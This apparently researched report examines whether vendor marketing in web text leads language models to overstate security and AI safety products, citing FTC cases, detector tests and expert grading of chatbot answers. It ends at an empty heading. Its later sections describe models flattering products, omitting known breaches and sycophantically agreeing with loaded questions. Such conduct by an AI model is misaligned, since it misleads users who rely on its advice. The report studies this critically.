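# Vendor marketing in web text and what language models say about security and AI safety products

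## How vendor marketing can reach a model's answer

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, most of which comes from the web. More than a billion people now use chatbots that run on these models, and many ask which product to buy or whether a product works. Some of those questions are about security and AI safety products. Much of the web text about these products comes from the companies that sell them, so a model may repeat the sellers' claims and overstate how well a product works compared with independent test results. Researchers have rarely measured this directly. Most relevant studies measured something close to it, such as which brands a model recommends or which pages a chatbot links to.

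A safety product here means a product sold to reduce a digital or AI risk. A virtual private network (VPN) such as NordVPN encrypts a user's internet traffic and sends it through the seller's servers. An antivirus program such as Bitdefender's scans a device for malicious software. An AI-text detector such as GPTZero estimates whether a machine wrote a passage. A guardrail such as Lakera Guard screens a language model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classes as unsafe.

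Vendor content is text that a company wrote or paid for about a product it sells. It takes several forms:

- A white paper looks like research and serves to win customers. Ponemon Institute's *The Cybersecurity Illusion* (2019), on companies that do not know whether their security tools work, sits on the website of AttackIQ, which sells software for testing such tools.
- Company blogs are the most common form. Sophos' *The cybersecurity trust reality in 2026*, a security company's account of how far customers trust security companies, is an example.
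- Trade sites often carry press releases unchanged, as ChannelBiz did with one from Nagomi Security about "cybersecurity debt".
- A contributed article runs in a publication that the company does not own, and it becomes a sponsored article if the company pays for the space. Halliday (2026), in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*, wrote for the technology site Built In about a field in which his own company, AirOps, works.
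- In a self-promotional list, the publisher ranks its own product first, as when a VPN company publishes "the ten best VPNs" and opens with its own.

A careful human reader can often use the logo, byline and web address to work out who wrote such a page, who paid for it and where it appeared.

### Why buyers cannot check the claims

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives economists' standard account of markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, using second-hand cars as the example. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer values the same car at one and a half times as much. Every car could then be sold to the benefit of both sides. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and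 is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars then refuse to sell. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which a buyer values at only 3*p*/4, so no cars are sold. Akerlof also concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out of the market, as well as the losses of cheated customers.

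*A Security Market for Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied the argument to security. His example, the Secustick memory stick, supposedly erased itself after several wrong passwords and had the approval of French intelligence. A review by Tweakers showed that the claims were unfounded, but such thorough reviews were rare. Firewall comparisons tended to report what reviewers could easily measure, such as packets of data per second, and leave out how secure the firewalls were. Makers of better products therefore had no good way to prove their quality and, Schneier argued, little reason to build them.

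For Debate Security's *Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy* (2020), the consultant Joseph Hubback interviewed more than 100 security buyers, sellers, assessors and officials. Ninety percent saw a problem with how well the technology works, and none could point to a common definition of efficacy. Only about a fifth of the chief information security officers mentioned penetration testing, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weak points, and only a couple of them spent large sums on it. Sellers spend heavily on sales and marketing, which pays for a good deal of text. Figures quoted in the same study put this spending at 41% of revenue across six large security firms in 2016–17, against 17% at Microsoft.

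Vendors paid for much of this evidence. Garrison Technology, a security company, funded Hubback's time. Sophos reports that 43% of respondents lack the skills or knowledge to assess vendors. *CISOs are skeptical about cybersecurity vendor claims*, a blog post from its rival Bitdefender, cites a survey by another company, Valimail, in which 42% said that security products deliver value "sometimes" but that proving it is difficult or impossible. A company that markets itself as more trustworthy than other vendors benefits from such numbers. Still, officials with nothing to sell have made the same complaint. Computer Weekly reported that Ian Levy of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told an audience that people buy security products on "unsubstantiated supplier claims". Infosecurity Magazine's *Current Market Forces Disincentivizing Cybersecurity, Says NCSC CTO* reports that Ollie Whitehouse,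 the centre's later technology chief, said that products do not always work as well in practice as claimed.

Akerlof's model assumes that the seller knows how good the product is. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argued that this does not hold for security. He started with a rational buyer's calculation. If an attack costs *C* and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* saves *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *Ss*). With invented figures, an attack that costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of happening carries an expected loss of $10,000, and a product that halves both cost and probability saves $7,500 of it. The calculation is simple, but nobody, including the seller, knows *S* or *s*.

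The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it reduces burglary. Hiring a burglar to test it would not settle the question, because the hired burglar may be incompetent or dishonest, and real burglars look for the gaps that the test missed. The seller has no better access to burglars than the buyer does. Grigg used the term "silver bullets" for products like this, which sellers present as effective with no rational means of backing the claim. He argued that buyers in such a market copy one another, because a manager who bought what everyone else bought escapes blame after a breach.

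Grigg offered anecdotes for this but no measurements, and later evidence has not settled the matter. In a Forrester survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security firm RSA, nearly all companies rated their security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents they had suffered. Grigg admitted in *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on his blog Financial Cryptography, that this did not help to decide between the two theories. The survey shows the buyers' ignorance, which both theories predict, but not what the sellers know.

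If security is a market for lemons, the vendor has an accurate figure for its product's performance, and disclosure could put that figure on the web, where models would learn it. In a market for silver bullets, an accurate figure may not exist anywhere, so a vendor can publish "99%" in good faith, and even a model trained on every page about the product would have no better figure to use.

Which theory fits probably depends on the product. A contributor to a cryptography mailing list, quoted in Leichter (2007), *interesting paper on the economics of security*, objected to the lemons comparison because each used car is unique and security products are not. Copies of a program are alike, so one competent test can inform every buyer. Testing works well for an AI-text detector, which a laboratory can run on thousands of passages of known authorship, and less well for a guardrail facing attackers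 who change their methods once they learn what it blocks. Some poor products may also score well on outside tests, a possibility that *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) builds into an experiment with a simulated market for AI systems. Their sellers then have every incentive to publish the scores. Spencer (2022), in *Characterising assurance*, found from interviews with British practitioners that sceptical stories about security certification had made them less willing to take certificates at face value.

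### Two routes from a white paper to an answer

A hypothetical vendor publishes a white paper saying that its product "blocks 99% of attacks". In a footnote, the company explains that it ran the test itself, on attacks it had collected. It repeats the figure in a press release, trade sites publish the release, and a few comparison articles copy the figure without the footnote.

One route is through training. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, stores pages that carry vendor marketing. The model's developer extracts the text and discards menus, logos and layout, which removes many of the clues to where the text came from. Filters then remove spam, garbled pages and duplicates. These filters mostly respond to how a text reads, so white papers tend to pass because they are fluent, orderly and full of technical vocabulary. Removing duplicates eliminates exact copies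 of a press release, but articles that reworded it may remain.

The remaining text enters pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. If the product's name and "99%" often occur together, the model becomes more likely to produce one after the other, while the footnote, which hardly anyone copied, has little influence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers how to respond to a request. Whoever writes an example about antivirus software may take the facts from a vendor's page or use another model that learned from the same pages. In preference optimisation, people or other models compare two answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. A rater who cannot test the product may well prefer a number stated confidently to a paragraph on mixed evidence. The later stages can also counteract the slant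 if the example answers attribute such figures to the seller and raters favour answers that do so.

The other route is retrieval. When a user asks, for example, whether a product is any good, the chatbot runs one or more web searches and passes text from the pages it finds to the model, which uses it to write an answer with links to some of those pages. In an analysis of 15,000 ChatGPT prompts, Halliday counted about 43,000 searches and 548,534 retrieved pages, only 15% of which were cited. A page can therefore inform an answer without being linked. On questions about a particular brand or product, company and product websites made up about 62% of citations by March 2026. These figures cover all kinds of brands and come from a company with an interest in the subject, so they show that sellers' pages can reach the model but are weak evidence about safety products in particular.

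How one would detect or correct a slant depends on whether the model learned it in training or retrieved it from the web. A figure learned in training comes without a source and can persist until the developer retrains the model, long after the company has withdrawn the white paper. A retrieved figure may come with a link that the user can inspect, and it can change overnight when someone edits the page. That is why marketers now practise generative engine optimisation, the writing and placing of web content so that AI assistants mention or cite it. What a model learned in training can also affect which products it searches for, and how readily it repeats a seller's page when the search also returns an independent test.

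### What counts as slant

In this report, "model belief" means what a model asserts, or rates as more likely, across many wordings of a question. The term implies nothing about inner states. A single answer of "99%" is weak evidence of what the model believes, since a slightly different question might produce "over 90%" or a refusal to give a number. If the model gives figures near 99% whether the user asks as a customer, a journalist or a sceptic, the pattern is stable enough to compare with evidence.

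A model's answers have a commercial slant when they depart from the independent evidence in a way that favours a seller. The slant takes three forms, which must be measured separately.

To test whether a model prefers a brand, a researcher asks it for recommendations many times and counts how often each product comes first. The counts alone do not establish slant, because the favourite may deserve its place, so the researcher must also compare them with a ranking from independent tests.

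A model can overstate a product's efficacy, meaning how well it does its job, such as the share of attacks it stops. The researcher calculates the overstatement by subtracting the measured figure from the one in the model's answer. Some overstatements don't include a number. For example, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, found models endorsing VPNs as protection against phishing. VPNs are not designed to stop phishing, which uses fake messages and sites to steal passwords.

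*Omitting limits or past incidents.* The researcher lists a product's documented weaknesses and counts how many appear in the answers. An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, for example by leaving out that the company lost its customers' data two years ago. Prakash and colleagues also noticed such omissions, including of how companies had handled data breaches, and tentatively suggested that marketing material might have caused both patterns.

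The following example of the efficacy measure uses invented numbers. Across many wordings of the question, a model's answers give 98% as the share of machine-written essays that an AI-text detector catches. Independent tests of the same version average 80%, so the efficacy slant is 98 − 80 = 18 percentage points.

That figure is incomplete without the false-alarm rate, the share of human-written essays that the detector wrongly flags. A detector that flagged every essay would catch all the machine-written ones and be useless. Suppose the model's answer also lists a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the tests found 10%, and a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written.

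| Invented example | According to the model | According to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays caught, out of 100 | 98 | 80 |
| Human-written essays wrongly flagged, out of 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Share of all flags that are correct | 92% | 47% |

A teacher who trusts the model's answer expects nearly every flag to be right. Going by the test results, more than half of the flags would fall on students who wrote their own essays. Most of this harm comes from the 9-point error in the false-alarm rate, so the 18-point slant in the catch rate reflects almost none of it. The same holds for antivirus programs and guardrails, where false alarms block legitimate files and requests. Debate Security lists the workload from false alarms among the ways security products fail their buyers.

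A gap of this kind can also have causes other than vendor marketing. The model may have learned the vendor's figure, but it may also have mixed up two products or recalled a test of an older version. Across many products, ordinary errors should fall on both sides of the truth, so errors that consistently favour the sellers are harder to attribute to chance. Even then, researchers would need an experiment that varies the training text or the retrieved pages to show that vendor content caused the pattern.

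### Advertisements inside chatbots

Since 9 February 2026 ChatGPT has also carried advertisements, which are separate from vendor marketing in web text. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced them for adults in the United States on the free tier and the cheaper paid tier, Go. By 21 October they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company labels each advertisement as sponsored, sets it apart from the answer and says that advertising does not influence the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system selects the advertisement and another writes the answer.

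A chatbot that has never carried an advertisement could still give commercially slanted answers, because its model learned from a seller's text or retrieved it. Unlike an advertisement, this slant requires no payment to the chatbot's operator and would appear in the answer without a label. Keeping advertisers from influencing answers does not address the effect of a white paper already in the training data.

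In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as conversations with a business-sponsored agent that open when a user clicks an advertisement. Such an agent's claims about a security product are vendor content in conversational form, though the user has at least clicked an advertisement to see them. A study of slant in ordinary answers would have to count these conversations separately.

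## Vendor claims compared with independent tests

For most safety products, nobody has published an independent figure to measure a model's slant against. Most of the figures that do exist come from university groups and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency that acts against companies whose advertising lacks adequate evidence. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law. The three companies discussed here settled, so no court tried the facts. This section includes weapons scanners and legal research tools, which are not strictly digital safety products, because their sellers made the same kind of claim and outsiders checked it.

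### Claims that rest on the wrong test

Workado sold an AI-text detector to marketers and other writers. Its website advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text.

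The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, which is what Workado's customers mostly submitted. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and machine writing was 74.5%, and it detected 53.2% of the machine-written texts. Those results were also public, and Workado ran no tests of its own.

When the FTC announced the settlement, it said "independent testing" had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose text, no better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, 53.2% is the share of machine-written text the detector caught, and the figure came from the model's own developers. If that figure and the 74.5% overall accuracy come from the same test, and half the test texts were human-written, the detector correctly cleared about 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8% of the human texts. It would have wrongly flagged about 4% of them, whereas a coin toss would flag half. A language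 model that learned "53% accurate" from the announcement would understate the detector's accuracy.

The settlement requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company must also describe that evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The description would appear with the claim on Workado's own site, but not in copies that crawlers saved before the company removed the 98% claim in about June 2024.

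IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and being trained on millions of faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition programs that companies submit and publishes the results. IntelliVision had submitted programs in 2019, 2022 and 2023. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, but by December 2023 its programs were outside NIST's top 100 on the false non-match rate, which is how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person. The "millions of faces" were pictures of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those pictures.

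Such a claim could be true. Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report* quotes NIST's finding that some developers' programs showed no detectable demographic difference in false matches. But IntelliVision had no test showing that its software was among them. Its claims stayed online from late 2018 to early 2024, and the NIST results that contradicted them were also online for part of that time. A model trained on the web could have learned from both, but the claim was probably easier to learn because it was a plain sentence, while the results were entries in a large set of measurements.

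### What "hallucination-free" covers

AI legal research tools fetch cases and statutes and have a language model write an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one such tool, Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) by relying on trusted content. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They publicly registered the questions beforehand so they could not pick ones the tools were known to fail. Legal experts graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85.4% of them.

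The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and gave accurate, properly sourced answers to 65%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were about 33% and 42%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, like Lexis+ AI, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62%, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A tool can keep its overall hallucination rate down by answering fewer questions, and that rate alone does not show a buyer whether it has done so.

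All three legal tools hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison. But the two Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. The comparison somewhat favors the legal tools, because GPT-4 had no documents to consult and had instructions not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

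LexisNexis's claim was true in a narrow sense, since the tool did link to real documents, but its answers could still be wrong. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case by a different judge. The slogan covers only "linked legal citations", so it becomes false when a comparison article shortens it to "hallucination-free".

The tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards, with the more careful wording "our promise is not perfection". Using the 17% today to judge what a chatbot says about Lexis+ AI would mean comparing the chatbot's claims with a product that LexisNexis has since replaced.

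### Promises in VPN advertisements

VPN ads seldom contain a figure to test, so researchers have compared their claims with what the technology can do. *Investigating Influencer VPN Ads on YouTube* (Akgul, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) searched the English subtitles of a random sample of about 1.4% of all YouTube videos for "VPN", and analysed 243 videos in which the presenter promoted a VPN for a sponsor. These had 63 million views, which suggests about 4.4 billion views of such videos across all of YouTube.

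In 154 of the videos, the presenter used absolute terms, such as "you are completely anonymous". Only 26 included the more realistic promise that a VPN helps. In 25, the presenter suggested that a VPN protects completely against all threats. Presenters said that a VPN protects passwords and other login details in 21 videos, and money or financial data in 18. Nearly all banking and login pages already encrypt their traffic, so a VPN usually adds little there. Some of these presenters warned only about public Wi-Fi, where the risk is more plausible.

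The exaggerations may have come from the presenters rather than the companies. Akgul and colleagues asked 14 VPN companies for the instructions they give presenters, and only Surfshark supplied them. Its materials contained about 30 talking points on features and benefits. Most of the 26 Surfshark advertisements kept fairly close to these, but four overstated the protection and two overstated the danger of going without a VPN. Evidence from one company is too limited for a general conclusion, but it is a reason to record the type of vendor content as well as the company behind it, since a seller's own page may be more accurate than the promotion it paid for. The payment is also not always visible. Of the 243 videos, 42 carried links that earn the presenter a commission, with no explicit disclosure.

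*All of them claim to be the best* (2022), a study of VPN users and providers, urged the FTC to oversee VPN advertising and cited Britain's ban on a misleading NordVPN advertisement. It is less clear whether VPN advertisements change what people believe. In *As Advertised?*, Akgul, Roberts and colleagues (2025) collected the full YouTube viewing histories of 217 people and asked them about VPNs and online threats. People who had seen more VPN advertisements knew more VPN brands and believed more strongly in exaggerated threats. Many participants held the false beliefs about VPNs that the advertisements spread, but those who had seen more of the advertisements were not significantly more likely to hold them. These findings are correlations in people, and a language model may respond differently to repetition.

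### False alarms and base rates

An AI-text detector gives each text a score and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold. Whoever sets the threshold chooses the false-alarm rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to score texts known to be written by people and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores. The detector then flags 1% of human texts, and testers still have to measure how much machine text it catches. Moving the threshold improves one rate and worsens the other, so a vendor that advertises only one rate can make that rate look as good as it likes.

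A buyer who knows both rates also needs the base rate *b*, the share of checked texts that are machine-written. If the catch rate is *c* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Accuracy, the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, is *bc* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*). Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine text, wrongly flags 1% of human text and checks 10,000 texts.

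| Invented example: machine-written texts in the 10,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% | 98.9% |

The detector is the same in every row. As machine-written texts become rarer, its accuracy rises, but a larger share of its flags are false. In the last row, a vendor could truthfully advertise "98.9% accurate" even though more than half of the flags are false and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

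Some commercial detectors do have very low false-alarm rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT's release, so every flag was an error. It calls the rates at which both products labelled these essays as AI "impressively low". GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the study also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts. The study could not estimate how much machine text the products missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI.

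Results on ordinary web pages are less favourable. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested an open version of Pangram's detector and another detector, Binoculars, on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. The two detectors agreed in flagging 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. For chance overlap to be that large, at least one detector must have wrongly flagged more than 5% of the pages. Requiring both to agree would have reduced wrong flags to 0.3% of the pages.

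Test results also depend on how AI text is defined. Some university rules count a text that a person drafted and a chatbot polished as machine-written, while others do not. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports high false-alarm rates, particularly under definitions that do not depend on how the text originated, even for Pangram, whose makers trained it specifically to avoid false alarms.

Detector accuracy depends even more on language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) describes tests of free public detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of human-written passages and tended to rate human writing as more machine-like than machine writing. A detector that the researchers had trained on Kazakh still flagged 7.6% of human passages at its default threshold. No single percentage therefore describes a detector's accuracy, and a chatbot that gives one without naming the kind of text omits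 information needed to interpret it, even if the percentage came from a good test.

Independent tests have generally found that guardrails stop a smaller share of attacks than their vendors advertise, especially when the attacks differ from those in the vendor's test set.

### Who runs and pays for the tests

Evolv Express is a walk-through weapons scanner that more than 800 US schools were using by November 2024. That month, the FTC alleged that its maker, Evolv, had falsely advertised that the scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, one of the scanners reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

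By "50% false-alarm rate", the FTC presumably meant that half of the people without weapons set off the scanner. A school that screens 1,000 students each morning would then have to search about 500. If the rate instead meant that half of the alarms were false, it would be an excellent result for a school, where hardly anyone carries a weapon, because every second alarm would find one. The first of Evolv's two main promises may have been close to true at high sensitivity and the second at low sensitivity, but a school can use only one setting at a time. NBC Chicago reported that a district in Rockford, Illinois, had spent more than $2.5 million on the scanners. The district's data showed five knives found and repeated alarms for items such as laptops.

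Evolv also presented customers with a test of its scanner by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped the centre design the test, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* adds that, according to the BBC, Evolv's claim that the UK government had tested and approved its technology was untrue. Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies* describes a 2021 test at a football stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in which the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives 58% of the time.

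An outside report that a seller had a part in is a harder problem for a language model than an ordinary sales page. A developer could, in principle, teach a model to discount what sellers write about their own products. But a report from a university or a safety centre looks like the evidence the model should trust instead, and the seller's part in it may come out only years later, if at all. Sellers also revise their claims, and the older wording survives in copies. Truth in Advertising found that Evolv promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" two months later and "safer zones" by November 2023.

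Even reputable antivirus testing laboratories commonly charge the makers of the products they test, which gives them a reason to keep those makers as customers. They also have a reason to be accurate, because their results would lose value if they became known for flattering clients. University researchers don't charge vendors but may depend on them for access. Thomson Reuters turned down three requests from Magesh and colleagues to use Westlaw's tool and agreed only after the researchers had published their first results. A failure is also easier to publish than a confirmation that a product works as advertised, so academic papers may make products look somewhat worse than they are.

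Some vendors make outside testing easier. Companies that submit their software to NIST accept that a poor score will be public, and an open version of a commercial detector lets outsiders run it on millions of pages. Independent tests sometimes support the seller, as tests on admissions essays did for GPTZero and Pangram under strict settings. A chatbot that repeats those sellers' claims about false alarms on similar essays is reporting the evidence correctly, but a bias measure that counts how often a model agrees with vendors would score its answer as slanted.

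## Expert grading of what models say about security products

In 2024 Prakash and colleagues posed 900 questions about everyday security to GPT-4 and graded every answer by hand. They then checked whether Llama 3 and Gemini made the same kinds of mistake. This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether models overstate what security products can do. None of the study's scores measures commercial slant, so the useful evidence is in the errors the graders recorded.

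In an earlier study, *Can Large Language Models Provide Security & Privacy Advice?*, Chen, Arunasalam and Celik (2023) asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether each of 122 common misconceptions about security and privacy was true. In tests over two days in March 2023, ChatGPT endorsed 16.4% of them and Bard 26.2%. Bard did worst on privacy tools such as VPNs and the anonymity browser Tor, where it endorsed 32%. Some of the misconceptions overrate a tool, such as the belief that a VPN keeps hackers out of a device, while others underrate one, such as the belief that a VPN does nothing to hide browsing from the internet provider. The error rates combine both kinds, so they show that the chatbots were unreliable but not that they favoured sellers.

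### Grading 900 answers

Most of Prakash's questions came from the FAQ pages of more than 50 organisations, including government agencies, universities, banks and security companies. The researchers wrote others from templates, such as one asking why a user should trust a given password manager. About half of the 900 questions were about logging in, and 163 were about antivirus software. The set includes 42 rewordings of ten questions, based on Google's search suggestions. The models answered without searching the web, so their answers reflect what they learned in training.

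The team chose an average of 1.7 authoritative sources per question and graded each answer for accuracy, thoroughness, relevance and directness. An answer was fully thorough only if it covered everything in the sources. Four researchers first graded the same 72 answers. They measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. After three rounds it reached 0.73 for accuracy and 0.63 for thoroughness. That is good for judgements of this kind, but people could still dispute what an answer should have included. A fifth researcher then joined, the team divided up the other 828 answers, and a second person spot-checked each grader's work.

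Of GPT's answers, 73% were fully accurate, 26% were partly accurate and 1% were mostly wrong. GPT gave fully accurate, thorough and relevant answers to 44% of the 398 questions about a particular product, platform or company, compared with 60% of the other 502.

This gap of 16 percentage points does not show that the answers flattered the products, because answers also lost marks for leaving out a step or naming a menu that had moved. Gemini, for example, sent Safari users to a "Preferences" item that no longer existed. Product questions often ask how to install or configure something, and only 57% of GPT's answers to how-to questions of all kinds were fully thorough. Much of the gap may therefore come from changing menus.

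Prakash and colleagues counted most of the recurring errors but did not sort them by who would gain from them. The right-hand column below lists who would gain from each error.

| Recurring error, all three models | Times recorded | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Padding before the answer | 260 | Nobody |
| Wrong or incomplete menu directions | 169 | Nobody |
| Outdated password advice | 65 | Nobody in particular |
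| Missing threats or countermeasures | 34 | Depends on the case |
| Overstated protection from a technology or product | 19 | Often its sellers |
| Treating HTTPS as proof that a site is safe | 15 | Mostly scammers |

The team graded Llama and Gemini only on 172 questions that GPT had answered imperfectly, so these counts don't show how often those two models made such errors overall. Even so, the category closest to commercial slant is one of the smallest.

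### Overstated protection and missing breaches

The 19 overstatements, which the study calls over-prescription, mostly concern what a technology can do. Gemini listed protection from malicious websites and phishing among the benefits of a good VPN. All three models said that VPNs could prevent identity theft. GPT said that, after a data breach, information sent through a VPN would be less useful to criminals. But a VPN's encryption ends at the VPN company's server, so a shop receives the same card number with or without a VPN, and a thief who breaks into the shop's records can steal it.

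Other cases are less clear. Some VPN apps include a filter that blocks known phishing sites, so Gemini's sentence could be true of a particular product but false of VPNs in general. The researchers also faulted the models for not mentioning that VPNs don't protect against attackers on a local network, such as public Wi-Fi. A VPN does hide traffic from eavesdroppers on the same Wi-Fi, though it does not stop an attack on the device itself. Some of the overstatements also don't promote any particular product. All three models recommended multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, as a defence against callers who fake their phone number. It does not stop such calls, and many services offer it free.

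The models also left out relevant information, though the study gives no count of these omissions. When asked about LastPass, a password manager, or Okta, a login service, GPT and Llama did not mention that both companies had suffered security incidents. Gemini mentioned the incidents only when asked about them. GPT included LastPass among its suggestions when asked whether a free password manager existed. None of the models advised choosing a VPN company based on how it had handled past incidents. GPT also tended not to mention whether a password manager's code was open to outside inspection. Llama wrongly described a Google password extension as open source.

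Users may not notice such errors. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of trust in chatbots for security tasks, participants who received flawed advice about antivirus software did not suspect that anything was wrong, although people trusted the accurate chatbot much more on that task.

### Marketing and the rival explanations

Prakash and colleagues suggested that the models had learned from too much marketing and too little current research, some of which is behind paywalls. Their evidence was that some answers read to the graders like product websites. One answer said that Dashlane, a password manager, "has earned the trust of millions of users worldwide". Prakash and colleagues could not inspect the training data and wrote that they could not confirm the idea. The resemblance is weak evidence, because a model trained to sound helpful and positive might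 describe a password manager in much the same way even if its training data contained no advertisements.

Stale data explains the outdated password advice better than marketing does. The models told users to mix character types and change passwords regularly. That was standard advice for years and still appears on old pages, although NIST has since dropped it. The researchers suggested marketing as an explanation for these errors too, but no security product obviously benefits from the advice. Stale data may also explain what the models said about HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers used to mark with a padlock. Looking for the padlock was once common consumer advice, but by 2019, 58% of phishing addresses used HTTPS, according to an industry report that the study cites.

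Outdated training data is a weaker explanation for why the models left out breaches. LastPass had disclosed an incident as early as 2015, long before any of these models were trained. Gemini could also discuss breaches when a question raised them, so at least that model had the information and did not volunteer it. Vendors' pages rarely mention their own breaches, and a model trained on those pages might learn to describe products without mentioning breaches either. But a habit of answering only what the user asked would have the same effect.

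Hallucination could also explain some of the errors. The models often credited antivirus products with call blockers and anti-theft tools that the official websites did not list. They cannot have copied these features from those websites, though they may have taken them from a competitor's page or an old review. Llama made up figures for battery use and compared them with playing Candy Crush. Other errors hurt the seller. Gemini described AVG's Hack Alerts, a real feature, as a scam, and denied that AVG's security app for iPhones existed. Errors that hurt the seller should be rare if marketing is the main source of errors about antivirus products, but the study reports too few examples to tell whether they are.

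The wording of the questions could also have affected the answers. "How can a VPN help protect against identity theft?" implies that it can, and a question about the benefits of a VPN can be answered without mentioning its limits. Models tend to go along with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model would overstate what a VPN does even if its training data contained no marketing. Marketing could also have entered the study through the questions, because many of them came from FAQ pages, including some on vendors' websites.

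The researchers did test rewordings, and they rated GPT's two answers "mostly similar" in 37 of 42 comparisons. But the rewordings kept the original question's meaning, including anything it took for granted, so they could not reveal an effect of the premise. Testing for that effect would also require a neutral version ("Does a VPN affect the risk of identity theft?") and a sceptical one. If the overstatement disappeared in the neutral version, agreeableness would be the likelier cause. If it appeared in all three versions, it would count as a model belief in the sense used here, and marketing would become a more plausible cause. Chen and colleagues found more sensitivity to wording. They phrased each misconception in five ways, and ChatGPT and Bard took at least two different positions on about 45% of the misconceptions.

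As a rough check on whether bad web pages cause wrong answers, the same study asked the chatbots for their sources and examined pages that came with incorrect answers. About 10% of those pages contained false information, while about 25% contained the correct answer. One of the pages with false information was from IBM, which sells blockchain technology, and it described the blockchain ledger as unchangeable without noting the exceptions. By these numbers, the chatbots misread a good page more often than they repeated a bad one. However, the sample was small, with only 20 pages for Bard. ChatGPT could not browse at the time and produced its links after the fact. Two-thirds of those links did not work, so they reveal little about what shaped its answers.

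Marketing is the most plausible explanation for the VPN claims, which resemble the promises in sponsored YouTube videos and are profitable for VPN companies if people believe them. It is a poor explanation for the menu directions and the password advice. It may have contributed to the 19 overstatements and the missing breaches, but grading only finished answers cannot distinguish it from other causes.

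### Vendors as the authority

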